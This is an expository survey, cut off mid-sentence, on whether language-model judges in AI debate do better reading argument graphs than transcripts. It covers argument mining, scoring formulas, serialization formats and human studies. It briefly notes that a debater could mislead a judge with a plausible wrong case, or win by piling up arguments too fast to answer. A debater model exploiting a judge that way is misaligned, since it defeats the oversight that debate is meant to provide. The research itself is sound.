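# Argument graphs versus debate transcripts as input for language-model judges

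## What the judge is given: a transcript or an argument graph

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot reliably answer alone. Two language models, the debaters, argue for opposite answers, and a judge decides between them. The judge may be a person or another language model, and usually knows less than the debaters. In most experiments the judge reads a transcript, which presents the debate as prose in the order the debaters spoke or wrote. The judge could instead read an argument graph, a set of arguments with directed links that show which arguments attack or support which others. Computer scientists have studied such graphs since the 1990s, but they began combining them with language models only in the past few years, and few studies have directly compared graphs with transcripts as input for a judge.

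### How a debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a game for training AI systems. Two debaters see a question, each state an answer, and then take turns making short statements. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so training rewards each debater for finding flaws in the other's case. In one example, a debater recommends Alaska for a holiday and the opponent recommends Bali. The first debater objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the opponent replies that the express service takes only two weeks. A judge can follow this exchange without having thought of any of these points beforehand.

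Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the empirical bet that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They also assume that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. If both are true, a weak judge can supervise strong debaters.

Experiments give mixed support to the idea that debate helps judges reach correct answers. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged which of two statements about an unfamiliar technology was true, before and after reading a debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Language-model judges did not improve consistently. In one setting, GPT-5.2 rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop just short of the usual threshold for significance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal,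 2026) covers a variant in which one model proposes an answer and a critic agrees or disagrees with it. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's points. In the other two, the judge tended to summarize the critic's speech as if it were testimony. How a judge uses the text it is given evidently matters, which is a reason to ask whether a different text would help it more.

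A typical transcript is short. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), debaters argued about a short story that the judge could see only in passages the debaters quoted. Each debater gave two speeches. The judge read all four, chose a winner and stated a confidence between 50% and 100%.

Irving and colleagues expected good debates to be unbranched. With ideal play, the debaters follow one line of argument to its end, and whoever changes the subject concedes. A graph of such a debate would add little to what the order of the speeches already shows. Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* that in ordinary debates, several arguments often converge on one claim, and one argument may bear on several others. If a graph helps at all, it probably helps with these debates, because a reader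 of the transcript has to work out the connections from the wording.

### Arguments, links and base scores

Suppose that two debaters disagree about a bridge. The first opens: "The bridge is unsafe. Inspectors found cracks in two supports." The second replies: "It passed last month's load test." The first answers: "The test skipped the cracked supports." That is the whole transcript. As a graph, with each link running from the lower argument to the one it branches from, the same debate looks like this:

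```
r  "the bridge is unsafe" (0.5)
├── support ── s  "inspectors found cracks in two supports" (0.8)
└── attack ─── a  "it passed last month's load test" (0.7)
               └── attack ── c  "the test skipped the cracked supports" (0.6)
```

An argument here is any statement a debater offers for or against another statement. An attack links an argument to one it counts against, and a support links an argument to one it counts in favour of. The root claim, *r*, is the claim under debate, and every other argument leads to it through these links.

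Early formal work had only attacks, so an argument could help another only by attacking its attacker, as *c* helps *r* by attacking *a*. In *On the bipolarity in argumentation frameworks*, Amgoud, Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex added support as an independent relation, so that *s* can favour *r* without attacking anything. A bipolar argumentation framework, or BAF, consists of a set of arguments, a set of attacks and a set of supports, with no numbers. For the bridge, the arguments are {*r*, *s*, *a*, *c*}, the attacks are {(*a*, *r*), (*c*, *a*)} and the only support is (*s*, *r*).

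A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, or QBAF, adds a function τ that gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1, which is the argument's strength before its attackers and supporters are considered. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition in which an argument cannot both attack and support the same argument. It also restricts QBAFs to trees, in which exactly one path runs from each argument to the root claim. An argument counts in favour of the root claim if that path contains an even number of attacks, and against it if the number is odd. In the bridge example, *c* reaches *r* through two attacks, so it counts in favour of the claim that the bridge is unsafe.

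Base scores came out of engineering design. *Automatic evaluation of design alternatives with quantitative argumentation* introduced them because design experts gave some arguments more weight than others, and it warned that choosing the scores is "far from simple". Language-model experiments support that warning, since they set the scores in quite different ways. Freedman and colleagues ask a language model to rate each argument, while Sanayei and colleagues give every argument 0.5. Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, give each contested proposal 0.5, the midpoint, so that the balance of attacks and supports decides its final strength. They give each argument from a speech 0.2 because that value produced reasonable results in early trials. The scores in the bridge example are also stipulated.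 A score of 0.8 for *s* means that the report of cracks is a fairly strong argument taken alone, not that the bridge has an 80% chance of being unsafe.

### Four routes to a verdict

Experiments compare four ways to reach a decision from a debate. In three of them, a language model reads some input and decides. In the fourth, the verdict comes from a gradual semantics, a fixed rule that computes each argument's final strength from the base scores and links. Most of these experiments use DF-QuAD, which Rago, Toni and colleagues present in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates*.

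| Condition | Input, for the bridge debate | What produces the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The three speeches, in order | A language model |
| Argument texts | The sentences *r*, *s*, *a* and *c*, without links | A language model |
| Serialized graph | The same sentences with their three links, and often the base scores | A language model |
| Formula | The links and base scores alone | A gradual semantics |

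Serialization means writing the graph out as text that a language model can read. A graph-reading judge is a model that judges from this text. A computed verdict is a verdict from the formula.

A comparison of transcript and graph is hard to interpret without the argument-texts condition, in which the judge reads the graph's statements without the links. Turning a debate into a graph both cuts the prose down to separate statements and adds links between them. If a graph-reading judge beats a transcript judge, the reduction to separate statements may be the only reason. Only a comparison with a judge that reads the same statements without links can show how much the links contribute. Similarly, if a verdict computed from the graph beats a transcript judge, that is little evidence about whether models can use graphs, because no model read the graph before the decision.

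Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, ran all four conditions on the same debates, after removing any announcement of the result from the text. However, successive conditions differ in more than one way. Language models wrote the argument texts from each speaker's point of view and could add their own reasons, so the texts may contain reasons that are not in the transcript. The judge that read the graph received the strength ratings and another model's estimate of the answer as well as the links. That model made its estimate from the original debate, and the main formula condition also uses the estimate as the root claim's base score, so the computed verdict depends partly on a judgment of the transcript.

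### Four things "accuracy" can mean

Verdict accuracy is the share of debates in which the verdict matches a reference answer. Studies use different kinds of reference answer but call the measure "accuracy" in each case.

For AI safety, the natural standard for judging a verdict is the true answer. Arnesen and colleagues use reading questions with a known correct option, and Elasky and colleagues use programming and logic problems that a computer can check. Freedman and colleagues check their computed verdicts against the true or false labels on claims.

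Other studies use the recorded winner. Han and colleagues experimented with six collections of debates. Two record which side won, one records whether the petitioner won before the US Supreme Court, and another records what Wikipedia editors decided about pages proposed for deletion.

A third kind of reference answer is a change in audience opinion. *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) describes a public debate series in which the audience votes before and after each debate, and the side that gains more support wins. On the motion "Millennials don't stand a chance", the side in favour gained 20 percentage points and its opponents gained 5. Han and colleagues also include this series, as well as online discussions judged by whether a reply changed the original poster's mind. Their headline accuracy pools all six collections, and the reference answer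 in each is something other than the truth about the matter under debate.

Last, Sanayei and colleagues compared models' rankings of arguments with the ranking produced by a formula, QuAD, the forerunner of DF-QuAD. They gave the models a numbered list of arguments without the links between them and asked for a ranking from strongest to weakest. A high score in their experiment means that a model agreed with the formula.

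A gain on one of these may not carry over to another, as the bridge example shows. If the cracks are superficial and the bridge is safe, the first debater still had the last word and left nothing unanswered, so a judge can correctly name that debater the winner and still be wrong about the bridge. Suppose that 80% of a town meeting thought the bridge unsafe before the debate and 10% thought it safe, and that the figures afterwards are 83% and 15%. The "safe" side wins the vote because it gained more, although most of the room still disagrees with it. The formula's ranking has even less to do with the facts. When all base scores are equal, it depends only on the links, so replacing the four sentences with four others linked in the same way would not change it.

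A judge can even improve against one reference while getting worse against another. *Winning on the Merits* (Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2017) predicted the winners of 118 debates from the same audience-vote series. Features of the speakers' language alone gave 66% accuracy, and adding an estimate of how strong each side's topics were raised it to 74%. Delivery evidently helps predict who will sway an audience. A judge that ignored delivery might therefore predict audience votes less accurately while identifying the true answer more often.

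### Why a graph might help, and why it might not

The simplest argument for graphs is that they spare the judge from working out how arguments are linked, which models do poorly. When Sanayei and colleagues had models rank the arguments of short online debates, the rankings agreed only weakly with the formula, with an average correlation of 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation rose to 0.32 when the prompt told the models to reason step by step and write out the links before ranking. This suggests that explicit links help, but the step-by-step reasoning may also have contributed. And because the formula is calculated from the links, agreement with it is the measure most likely to improve when models attend to them.

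Graphs should also make dropped points easier to see. In the bridge debate, the second debater never answers the report of cracks. A reader of the transcript has to notice that the reply is missing, whereas the graph shows that no attack points at *s*. Transcript judges may need prompting to look for dropped points. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win (2025)* explicitly instructs its judge to note claims that drew no response. Human debaters and judges have long kept shorthand notes of who answered what to catch these omissions.

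An argument graph may also reduce the influence of style on the judge. Elasky and colleagues note that language-model judges tend to favour longer answers and answers in a particular position, and a set of short linked statements leaves less room for either bias. But the statements still appear in some order, which could influence the judge. And if a model sets the base scores by reading the arguments, confident wording can raise a score.

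But the graph's links may be wrong. When Cunningham and colleagues had experts in EU politics label pairs of statements from parliamentary debates as attack, support or neither, agreement between the experts was only fair to moderate. The best model matched the final labels 74% of the time. At that rate, if errors were independent, all three links in the bridge graph would be right only about 40% of the time. The bridge is an easier case than a parliamentary debate, but if just one link were wrong, with *c* pointing at *r* instead of *a*, the strongest reply in the debate would count for the other side. A second model can check the graph, but it also makes mistakes. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (Bąba and Chudziak, 2026), a model reviewer objected to almost one in ten correct graphs and was inconsistent on identical inputs.

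Even a correct graph leaves things out. Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex (2013), in *Bipolarity in argumentation graphs*, observe that support has no single interpretation, so one label may cover both a piece of evidence and a condition the claim depends on. Shortening a speech to a sentence may remove qualifications and quoted passages, and in debates like those of Arnesen and colleagues, the judge sees the source only through quotations. Making unanswered arguments visible may also have a drawback. Some competitive debaters speak very fast to make more arguments than their opponents can answer, and a judge who counts every unanswered argument as a point won would reward a model for using the same tactic.

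## Recovering the argument graph from a transcript

Debaters produce a transcript, so a person or a program must build the graph before a judge can read it. This takes four steps: splitting the text into arguments, finding the pairs that are linked, labelling each link as attack or support, and setting the base scores. Researchers call the first three steps argument mining. Language models can attempt all four, but each step involves choices that the transcript leaves open, and an early mistake carries over into the later steps.

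### Splitting the text into arguments

The first speech in the bridge debate became two arguments, the claim that the bridge is unsafe (*r*) and the report of cracks (*s*). A model could just as reasonably keep the speech whole, as "the bridge is unsafe because inspectors found cracks in two supports". The load test would then attack this combined argument, and the graph would no longer show that the second debater never answered the report of cracks. A model can also distort the graph by keeping both copies of a point that a debater makes in two speeches, because the root claim then gains two supporting arguments from one reason.

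Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, handle such problems with a series of prompts to OpenAI's GPT models. One prompt merges components that repeat or complete each other. Another rewrites fragments so they make sense alone, which would turn "it passed" into "the bridge passed". A third adds premises that the speaker left unstated, such as the assumption that cracks in two supports make a bridge unsafe. Adding a premise is risky in a debate because, even if the speaker meant it, no debater said it and the opponent had no chance to answer it.

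On 42 short arguments from a textbook, the system identified the main conclusion 92.5% of the time. Its F1 score for finding the individual components was 0.76, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines precision (the share of the system's findings that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct items that it finds). The system often merged sentences that the textbook's author had split, but this didn't change the meaning.

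The same approach scores far lower when components must match the human annotators' text exactly. Under that rule, the F1 for links on a collection of student essays was 0.004. When the researchers supplied the annotators' components, it rose to 0.23, and on medical abstracts it rose from 0.21 to 0.52. The near-zero result therefore mostly reflects the exact-match requirement, which doesn't matter for judging. But even with the annotators' components, the models missed or invented many links. Pirozelli and colleagues also found that the graphs varied considerably between runs, so two judges of the same debate could receive different graphs.

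### Finding and labelling the links

Bhargava, Tonelli and colleagues had models extract complete graphs from the BBC discussion programme *Question Time*, Reddit threads about the 2016 US presidential debates, and conversations in a cooperative mystery game (*Argument Structure Prediction in Online Conversations*, 2026). The main difficulty was finding the links between statements, largely because speakers leave them implicit. Attacks were also rare, at about 1.5 per conversation compared with 6 supports. About a quarter of the links on Reddit and in the game joined statements at least three sentences apart, compared with about 7% on *Question Time*. Debates between models probably contain more attacks, but a rebuttal often answers a point made many sentences earlier, in the previous speech.

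The number of possible links grows much faster than the number of arguments. Four arguments form 6 pairs, and 39 form 741. Cunningham and colleagues worked with parliamentary debates of 107 to 198 arguments, or 5,671 to 19,503 pairs. Most pairs in a typical graph have no link, so even a low false-positive rate can add nearly as many false links as there are true ones. In a debate with 39 arguments and 38 true links, a model that wrongly links 5% of the other 703 pairs adds about 35 false links.

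To limit the work, Cunningham and colleagues allow an argument to attack or support only earlier arguments. This fits replies, but it excludes rebuttals that a debater makes in advance. For example, if the first speech about the bridge warned that the load test skipped the cracked supports, that warning could not be recorded as an attack on the later argument that the bridge passed.

Attacks are the hardest relation to label. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *From Argument Components to Graphs*, gave models pairs of statements that human annotators had marked in the same paragraph of a student essay, and asked them to label each pair as support, attack or none. The best method without task-specific training scored an F1 of 0.63 on supports, 0.70 on unlinked pairs and only 0.43 on attacks. The test set had 42 attacks, so the last score is imprecise, but the weakness matters because rebuttals are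 attacks.

That method uses debate to build the graph. Two models argue for the two most probable labels, and a stronger model judges the debate. Debating all 2,407 pairs improved 249 labels and made 236 worse. The researchers added a confidence gate, which sends a pair to debate only if the first model is unsure of its label. With the gate at its best setting, the models debated 332 pairs, improving 84 labels and making 48 worse. The average F1 across the three labels was 0.585, compared with 0.561 when they debated every pair. But a stronger model working alone reached 0.578, and the researchers did not test whether the gated method's small lead was statistically significant. When the first model was confident, it was usually right, and a debater's plausible case for the wrong label sometimes misled the judge.

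Some attacks do not fit the usual format. In the bridge debate, *c* is the argument that passing the load test does not show the bridge to be safe, because the test skipped the cracked supports. This is consistent with the bridge having passed. Philosophers call this an undercut, an attack on the step from a reason to a conclusion. Pirozelli and colleagues represent undercuts by adding an extra node to the inference and pointing the attack at it. A BAF has no such node, so the bridge graph shows the undercut as an attack on *a*. Because *a* and *c* can both be true, a model might label the pair as unlinked, and the graph would then lose the first debater's reply.

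Researchers also disagree about how closely two arguments must be related to count as linked. Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics*, extracted graphs from ten short debates they had created, with about ten arguments each. Their method linked roughly 80% of all possible pairs of arguments. A ten-argument tree, in which every argument except the root claim has exactly one outgoing link, would link 20%. Both kinds of graph may be defensible, but the dense one requires far more work from a judge and gives a formula many more influences to combine.

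Their method asks a model to choose among "attack", "support" and "unrelated" for each pair, and reads off the probability of each answer. It keeps a link only if the probability *p* of attack or of support is above one half, and gives the link a strength of 2*p* − 1. When the model was instead asked to state a label and a strength directly, 17.75% of the attacks were by speakers on their own arguments, compared with 7.17% when the probabilities were used. In a debate with fixed sides, an attack on one's own argument is usually an extraction error, so these attacks are a warning sign that is easy to compute even when no correct graph exists for comparison. Banning them outright would also hide the cases where a debater really does contradict an earlier point. Han and colleagues, whose experiment is described later, use the speaker's identity when they build the graph.

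### Setting the base scores

Unless researchers fix the base scores by rule, a model has to estimate them. Models asked directly tend to give nearly every argument a high score. In the debates of Alfano and colleagues, a model's stated scores averaged 0.76, with a standard deviation of only 0.11. In one debate about a carbon tax, all seven arguments received 0.8 or 0.9.

The researchers spread the scores out by measuring how predictable each argument's words are to the model, given the debate so far. For each argument they average the logarithms of the word probabilities and rescale the averages to run from 0 to 1. They then raise the stated score if the argument is more predictable than average, and lower it if it is less so:

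```
adjusted score = stated score × (1 + predictability − average predictability)
```

Results above 1 are capped at 1. The adjustment raised the standard deviation to 0.25. In the carbon tax debate, an appeal not to ignore "the immediate economic reality" fell from 0.9 to 0.40, while the point that the revenue could pay for renewable energy rose from 0.8 to 1.

A wider spread of scores may not be more accurate, and Alfano and colleagues had no reference scores to check it against. Predictability is also a doubtful measure of an argument's strength. A specific, surprising finding, such as cracks in two particular supports, may be the best evidence in the debate and still be harder to predict than a familiar slogan.

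### Checking an extracted graph

Bąba and Chudziak tested their model reviewer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, on 112 small graphs drawn by human annotators. They damaged each copy of a graph in one of four ways: removing a required field, giving two items the same identifier, pointing a link at something that did not exist, or making supports circular. For each kind of damage, the reviewer caught between 96% and 100% of cases in at least one of three attempts.

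An ordinary program caught every case and took about a millisecond, while the model took almost three seconds. The program raised no false alarms, but the model wrongly flagged 11 of the 112 undamaged graphs and gave inconsistent verdicts on 6.2% of them. It wrongly flagged 13.8% of the undamaged graphs that contained an exception (a premise that blocks an argument) and 5.6% of those that didn't. In some cases it had treated the exception as a support, which is much the same confusion that makes attacks hard to label.

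Bąba and Chudziak therefore propose running the most reliable checks first. A program tests the graph's form, and a solver then works out whether the main claim survives the attacks on it. A model reviews only what these tools cannot decide. Uncertain cases go to debate, and a person decides whatever remains. The researchers have tested the program and the model reviewer, but not the solver or the whole sequence.

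The errors most likely to mislead a judge leave the graph's form intact, unlike the four kinds of damage. If *c* points at *r* instead of *a*, the program still passes the graph because every identifier is valid and no supports run in a circle. A reader can notice the mistake only by comparing the graph with the debate, and the experiment did not measure how often a model would notice it.

### Ranking arguments without seeing the links

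For their ranking experiment, Sanayei and colleagues took graphs that human annotators had drawn, then removed the links. Nineteen of the debates came from DebatePedia, an online encyclopedia of pro and con arguments, and averaged 13 arguments each. The other three were the acts of *Twelve Angry Men*, a play about a jury deliberating on a homicide case, and had 39, 33 and 11 arguments. The models saw the arguments in their original order. Because people had already split the debates into arguments, the setup is closer to the argument-texts condition than to giving a judge a raw transcript.

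The main experiments used GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B, with three runs each. Smaller tests added Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1. All but DeepSeek R1 date from 2024, so current models may well score higher.

The reference ranking came from the QuAD formula, in which τ is an argument's base score and σ its final strength:

```
no links in:      σ(x) = τ(x)
attackers only:   σ(x) = τ(x) × product of (1 − σ) over the attackers
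supporters only:  σ(x) = 1 − (1 − τ(x)) × product of (1 − σ) over the supporters
both:             σ(x) = the average of the two results above
```

Every base score is 0.5, as in the experiment. In the bridge debate, nothing attacks or supports *s* and *c*, so they stay at 0.5. The attack from *c* halves the strength of *a* to 0.25. For *r*, the attack alone would give 0.375 and the support alone 0.75, and its final strength is the average of the two, 0.5625. The reference ranking is therefore *r* first, *s* and *c* tied for second, and *a* last.

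The table shows the average Spearman rank correlation between the models' rankings and the formula's, where unrelated rankings would score about 0. Link F1 compares the links that models wrote out in the step-by-step conditions with those in the annotators' graphs. A link counts only if both ends and the label are correct.

| Prompt | DebatePedia: rank correlation | DebatePedia: link F1 | *Twelve Angry Men*: rank correlation | *Twelve Angry Men*: link F1 |
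|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.11 | – | 0.11 | – |
| One example ranking | 0.26 | – | 0.24 | – |
| Three example rankings | 0.29 | – | 0.24 | – |
| Step by step, no example | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Step by step, one worked example | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Step by step, three worked examples | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.56 |

Results were clearly better on the shorter debate. With the plain prompt, the correlation was 0.25 on the short third act of the play, compared with 0.10 and −0.02 on the longer first and second acts. With three worked examples, it was 0.43, compared with 0.33 and 0.28. Three acts of one play are a small sample, but link recovery followed the same pattern.

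The order of the arguments also mattered. Sanayei and colleagues shuffled each debate in five random ways that respected the direction of the links, which leaves the formula's scores unchanged, and tested Llama 3 70B again. With three worked examples, its correlation fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on DebatePedia and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. With the plain prompt on the play, it rose from 0.09 to 0.11. The researchers conclude that models rely more on the flow of the dialogue than on the structure of the argument. But the two are hard to separate, because a reply usually comes soon after the statement it answers. The original order is therefore real evidence of the links, and shuffling removes it.

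With the plain prompt, models agreed most with the formula on the shortest quarter of arguments (0.42) and least on the second-longest quarter (0.11). Agreement also varied with position in the debate, from 0.31 in the second quarter to −0.04 in the third. With three worked examples, agreement barely varied with length (0.63 to 0.69) but still varied with position (0.41 to 0.72). A typical DebatePedia debate has only about three arguments in each quarter, so small differences between quarters mean little.

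Larger Llama models did better than smaller ones. The smallest often broke the required output format, as did DeepSeek R1, which was trained specifically for step-by-step reasoning, so some low scores may reflect trouble with the format as well as the arguments. DeepSeek R1 matched the best general models on the play but did worse than all of them on DebatePedia.

A model may also judge arguments well and still correlate poorly with the formula, because the formula does not take their content into account. One DebatePedia debate is about whether random sobriety tests deter drunk driving. An argument in favour cites a US Centers for Disease Control finding of 20% fewer alcohol-related crashes in states with checkpoints. An opponent replies that repeat offenders are unlikely to be deterred. The formula gives the crash argument 0.25, the lowest score in the debate, because it has an attacker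 and no supporter. The reply gets 0.5 because nobody answered it. A model that ranks the crash argument above the reply may be judging sensibly, but that ranking lowers its correlation with the formula.

Equal base scores also produce many ties. Four of the eight arguments in that debate score exactly 0.5 and two score 0.25. A model still has to list the tied arguments in some order, and nothing in the formula makes one order better than another.

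### Did finding the links improve the rankings?

Sanayei and colleagues observe that the prompts with the best link recovery also had the best rankings, and suggest that capturing the structure helps models come closer to the formula's order. That may be true, but the experiment cannot show it. No condition gave the models the true graph, so they always worked from links they had inferred themselves, and the prompts that improved those links also changed other things.

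Worked examples show a model what kind of ranking the researchers want. Three example rankings with no links raised the DebatePedia correlation from 0.11 to 0.29, about half of the total gain. Examples also show what the annotators' graphs look like. In every graph in the study, each argument except the root claim has exactly one outgoing link, and in many debates most of those links go to the same claim. With one example, GPT-4o found 74% of the true DebatePedia links, compared with 75% without one, but the share of its listed links that were correct rose from 36% to 74%. The improvement came from listing fewer extra links, which the model could do simply by learning that each argument gets one.

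The results for individual models also fit poorly with the idea that recovering links more accurately improves ranking. When GPT-4o was given three worked examples instead of one on DebatePedia, its link F1 barely changed, from 0.74 to 0.73, but its rank correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.54. Claude 3 Sonnet showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Command R+ had its highest rank correlation, 0.47, when its link F1 was only 0.09. With three examples, its link F1 rose to 0.72 but its correlation was slightly lower, at 0.43. Command R+ accounts for nearly all of the rise in average link F1 from 0.54 to 0.71. On *Twelve Angry Men*, one worked example raised average link F1 from 0.36 to 0.59, although the second figure excludes Command R+, which produced no valid list. The rank correlation rose only from 0.31 to 0.32.

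Short debates add to the problem because they make both tasks easier, which produces a correlation between the two even if neither affects the other. Memory may also contribute, since the play and the encyclopedia are public, and Sanayei and colleagues note that examples can prompt a model to recall text from its training data. To isolate the effect of the links, an experiment would have to keep the prompt and examples fixed and compare correct links with no links or wrong ones.

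### What a graph does for human readers

*Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics* (Vesic, Yun and Teovanovic, 2022) compared how people judge arguments with and without a graph. Students in Belgrade rated the strength of arguments in 16 short tasks. Fifty-seven saw the text with a diagram of the attacks, and 41 saw only the text. Each task had two to four arguments and no support relations. Before starting, the students completed a tutorial that used three example diagrams to explain attacks.

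The study measured how often the ratings followed principles that theorists have proposed for formulas. Void precedence requires every unattacked argument to rank above every attacked one. Average compliance was 47% without the diagram and 73% with it. Independence requires that adding an unrelated argument not change the ranking of the others. Compliance with this principle was 73% without the diagram and 89% with it. The group with diagrams did better on all 44 measures, and the difference was statistically significant on 27.

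Sanayei and colleagues cite this study as evidence that the principles behind QuAD closely match human judgment, but its figures only partly support this because, without a diagram, people followed void precedence less than half the time.

Following the principles is also different from judging correctly. The largest gain in compliance, from 25% to 64%, was on a form of anonymity, which requires people to rate arguments in the same pattern whenever two debates have the same structure, regardless of content. The diagram evidently drew attention to the structure, which should help a judge notice a dropped point but could also lead them to overrate a weak argument that nobody answered. The students partly resisted this. Even with the diagram, they followed maximality, which requires the top rating for every unattacked argument, only 57% of the time.

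A larger experiment found no benefit from diagrams. In *Human Compliance with Normative Principles in Argumentation*, Petrović, Teovanović and colleagues (2024) gave 1,048 people in the UK and the US one set of three arguments each, with or without a diagram. In one set, *A* is the claim that it will not rain, *B* is the objection that there are clouds, and *C* is the reply that clouds of that type do not produce rain. The attacks form the same chain as *c*, *a* and *r* in the bridge debate. According to the theory, *C* defeats *B* and so restores *A*, which should end up stronger than *B*. Only 10% to 17% of people in each group rated the arguments that way, and the diagram made no significant difference. On average, people rated *A* below *B*, perhaps because *A* is a claim with no reason attached.

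This experiment had no tutorial, and Petrović and colleagues suggest that people may need one before a diagram helps them. A programming error also left the groups very unequal in size, which made an effect somewhat harder to detect. *Human compliance with computational argumentation principles* (2026) supports the suggestion about tutorials. In its second experiment, diagrams again improved compliance with the original principles but not with newly added ones, including the restoration of a defended argument. A short tutorial improved performance on several principles. People who had only the text also did better after drawing the graph themselves, which is much like writing out the links before ranking.

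## How the way a graph is written changes what a model reads

A language model reads text in sequence, so someone has to write the graph out as text before a judge can use it. The same graph can be written in many ways, and the choice can change a model's answers considerably. Most experiments on this use abstract graphs instead of debates. They still matter here because writing the graph out badly could by itself make a judge that reads graphs do worse than one that reads transcripts.

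### The bridge debate in five formats

An edge list gives the arguments first and then one line per link:

```
r: the bridge is unsafe
s: inspectors found cracks in two supports
a: it passed last month's load test
c: the test skipped the cracked supports
(s, r, support)
(a, r, attack)
(c, a, attack)
```

Each link puts two labels side by side, but the texts they stand for are elsewhere. To find the answer to the load test, a reader has to look up its label, *a*, scan the list for links that end in *a*, and then go back to see what *c* stands for. By convention, the first item in the brackets is the attacker, so a model that takes the second item as the attacker will reverse every link.

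An adjacency list groups the links by argument:

```
r: the bridge is unsafe | supporters: s | attackers: a
s: inspectors found cracks in two supports | supporters: none | attackers: none
a: it passed last month's load test | supporters: none | attackers: c
c: the test skipped the cracked supports | supporters: none | attackers: none
```

Each argument's line now lists everything that bears directly on it, and the entry for *s* shows that nobody answered the report of cracks. But an adjacency list can record either what each argument attacks or what attacks it, so an entry such as "a: c" is ambiguous without the word "attackers".

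JSON, a common format for exchanging data between programs, names each part of a link:

```
{"arguments": {"r": "the bridge is unsafe",
               "s": "inspectors found cracks in two supports",
               "a": "it passed last month's load test",
               "c": "the test skipped the cracked supports"},
 "links": [{"from": "s", "to": "r", "type": "support"},
           {"from": "a", "to": "r", "type": "attack"},
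           {"from": "c", "to": "a", "type": "attack"}]}
```

The words "from" and "to" make the direction of each link harder to misread. The links are still as far from the texts as in the edge list, and the punctuation makes the input longer.

An indented tree needs no labels, because each argument appears under the one it supports (+) or attacks (-):

```
the bridge is unsafe
  + inspectors found cracks in two supports
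  - it passed last month's load test
      - the test skipped the cracked supports
```

Here a model is most likely to misread the sign. Both the load test and the reply to it carry a minus, although they are on opposite sides of the debate. A model that takes every minus to mean "against the root claim" will count the first debater's reply for the second debater. An argument can also end up far from the claim it supports. If the load test came first and had ten replies beneath it, the report of cracks would be a dozen lines below its claim. An argument that bears on two others has to appear twice.

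Plain sentences look most like the text that models usually read:

```
The claim is that the bridge is unsafe. Inspectors found cracks in two supports,
which supports the claim. Against the claim, the bridge passed last month's load
test. Against that, the test skipped the cracked supports.
```

This version depends on its wording, which is ambiguous in two places. "Against that" could refer to the load test or the original claim, and "supports" could mean parts of the bridge or a kind of link.

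### Early evidence that the format matters

*Talk like a Graph* (Fatemi, Halcrow and Perozzi, 2023) compared nine ways of writing random graphs as text. The node labels were numbers, letters or people's names, including those of politicians and television characters. The links appeared as pairs in brackets, as lists of each node's neighbours, or as statements, for example that two people are friends. The main model was Google's PaLM 62B. It had to count the nodes, the links and one node's links, list a node's neighbours, and say whether two nodes were linked and whether the graph contained a loop.

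Grouping helped when the question was about one node. With a plain prompt, PaLM listed a node's neighbours correctly 53.8% of the time from grouped lists and 19.8% of the time from bracketed pairs.

The paper's main claim is that the right format improves accuracy by 4.8 to 61.8 percentage points. These figures are gaps between the best and worst formats, and they depend on the prompt as well as the task. The largest gap, 75.2% against 13.4%, was for counting one node's links when the prompt included worked examples. With a plain prompt, the gap on the same task was 16 points. The worked examples greatly improved accuracy for the two formats that numbered the nodes, while accuracy for the other seven stayed below 18%. Much of the largest gap therefore probably comes from the node labels rather than the layout.

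PaLM was also poor at these tasks. With plain prompts, it averaged 44.5% on whether two nodes were linked, while always answering "no" would have scored about 54%. The size of the gaps is therefore weak evidence about current models.

In one experiment, Fatemi and colleagues labelled the links in a graph with a random mix of ten relationships, such as colleagues and neighbours, instead of only "friends", and a smaller model did about as well as before. But none of the questions depended on which relationship a link had, whereas a judge has to tell attacks from supports.

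### Changing the labels, the order and the syntax separately

Many of the formats in that study differed in several ways at once. In *Lost in Serialization*, Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues (2026) separated three such differences: node labels, the structure and order of links, and syntax. They tested six models on 49 graph tasks with 100 graphs each. Two were small Qwen models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and two were G1 models, which are the same Qwen models after further training on graph problems. The other two were OpenAI's gpt-oss models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters and no special graph training.

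The researchers tested the effect of node labels by renumbering each graph's nodes in ten random ways and re-sorting the links, so that only the numbering changed. G1's accuracy fell more than Qwen's. In one task, the correct answer in the original data always split the nodes into two runs of consecutive numbers, a shortcut that a model could learn in training. On numerical tasks, however, G1's answers to the same graph varied less across numberings than Qwen's, mainly because G1 was right more often.

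Shuffling an edge list hurt G1's performance most. In a sorted list, links from the same node sit together, and shuffling scatters them. Shuffling an adjacency list hurt it much less, because each node's links stay in one place. Full tables with a row and column for every node often gave poor results, perhaps because their size grows with the square of the number of nodes.

For syntax, the researchers kept the edge list and rewrote it as JSON and in the code conventions of two graph libraries, NetworkX and PyG. Accuracy varied as follows, measured as the standard deviation across the four versions of each task and averaged over tasks:

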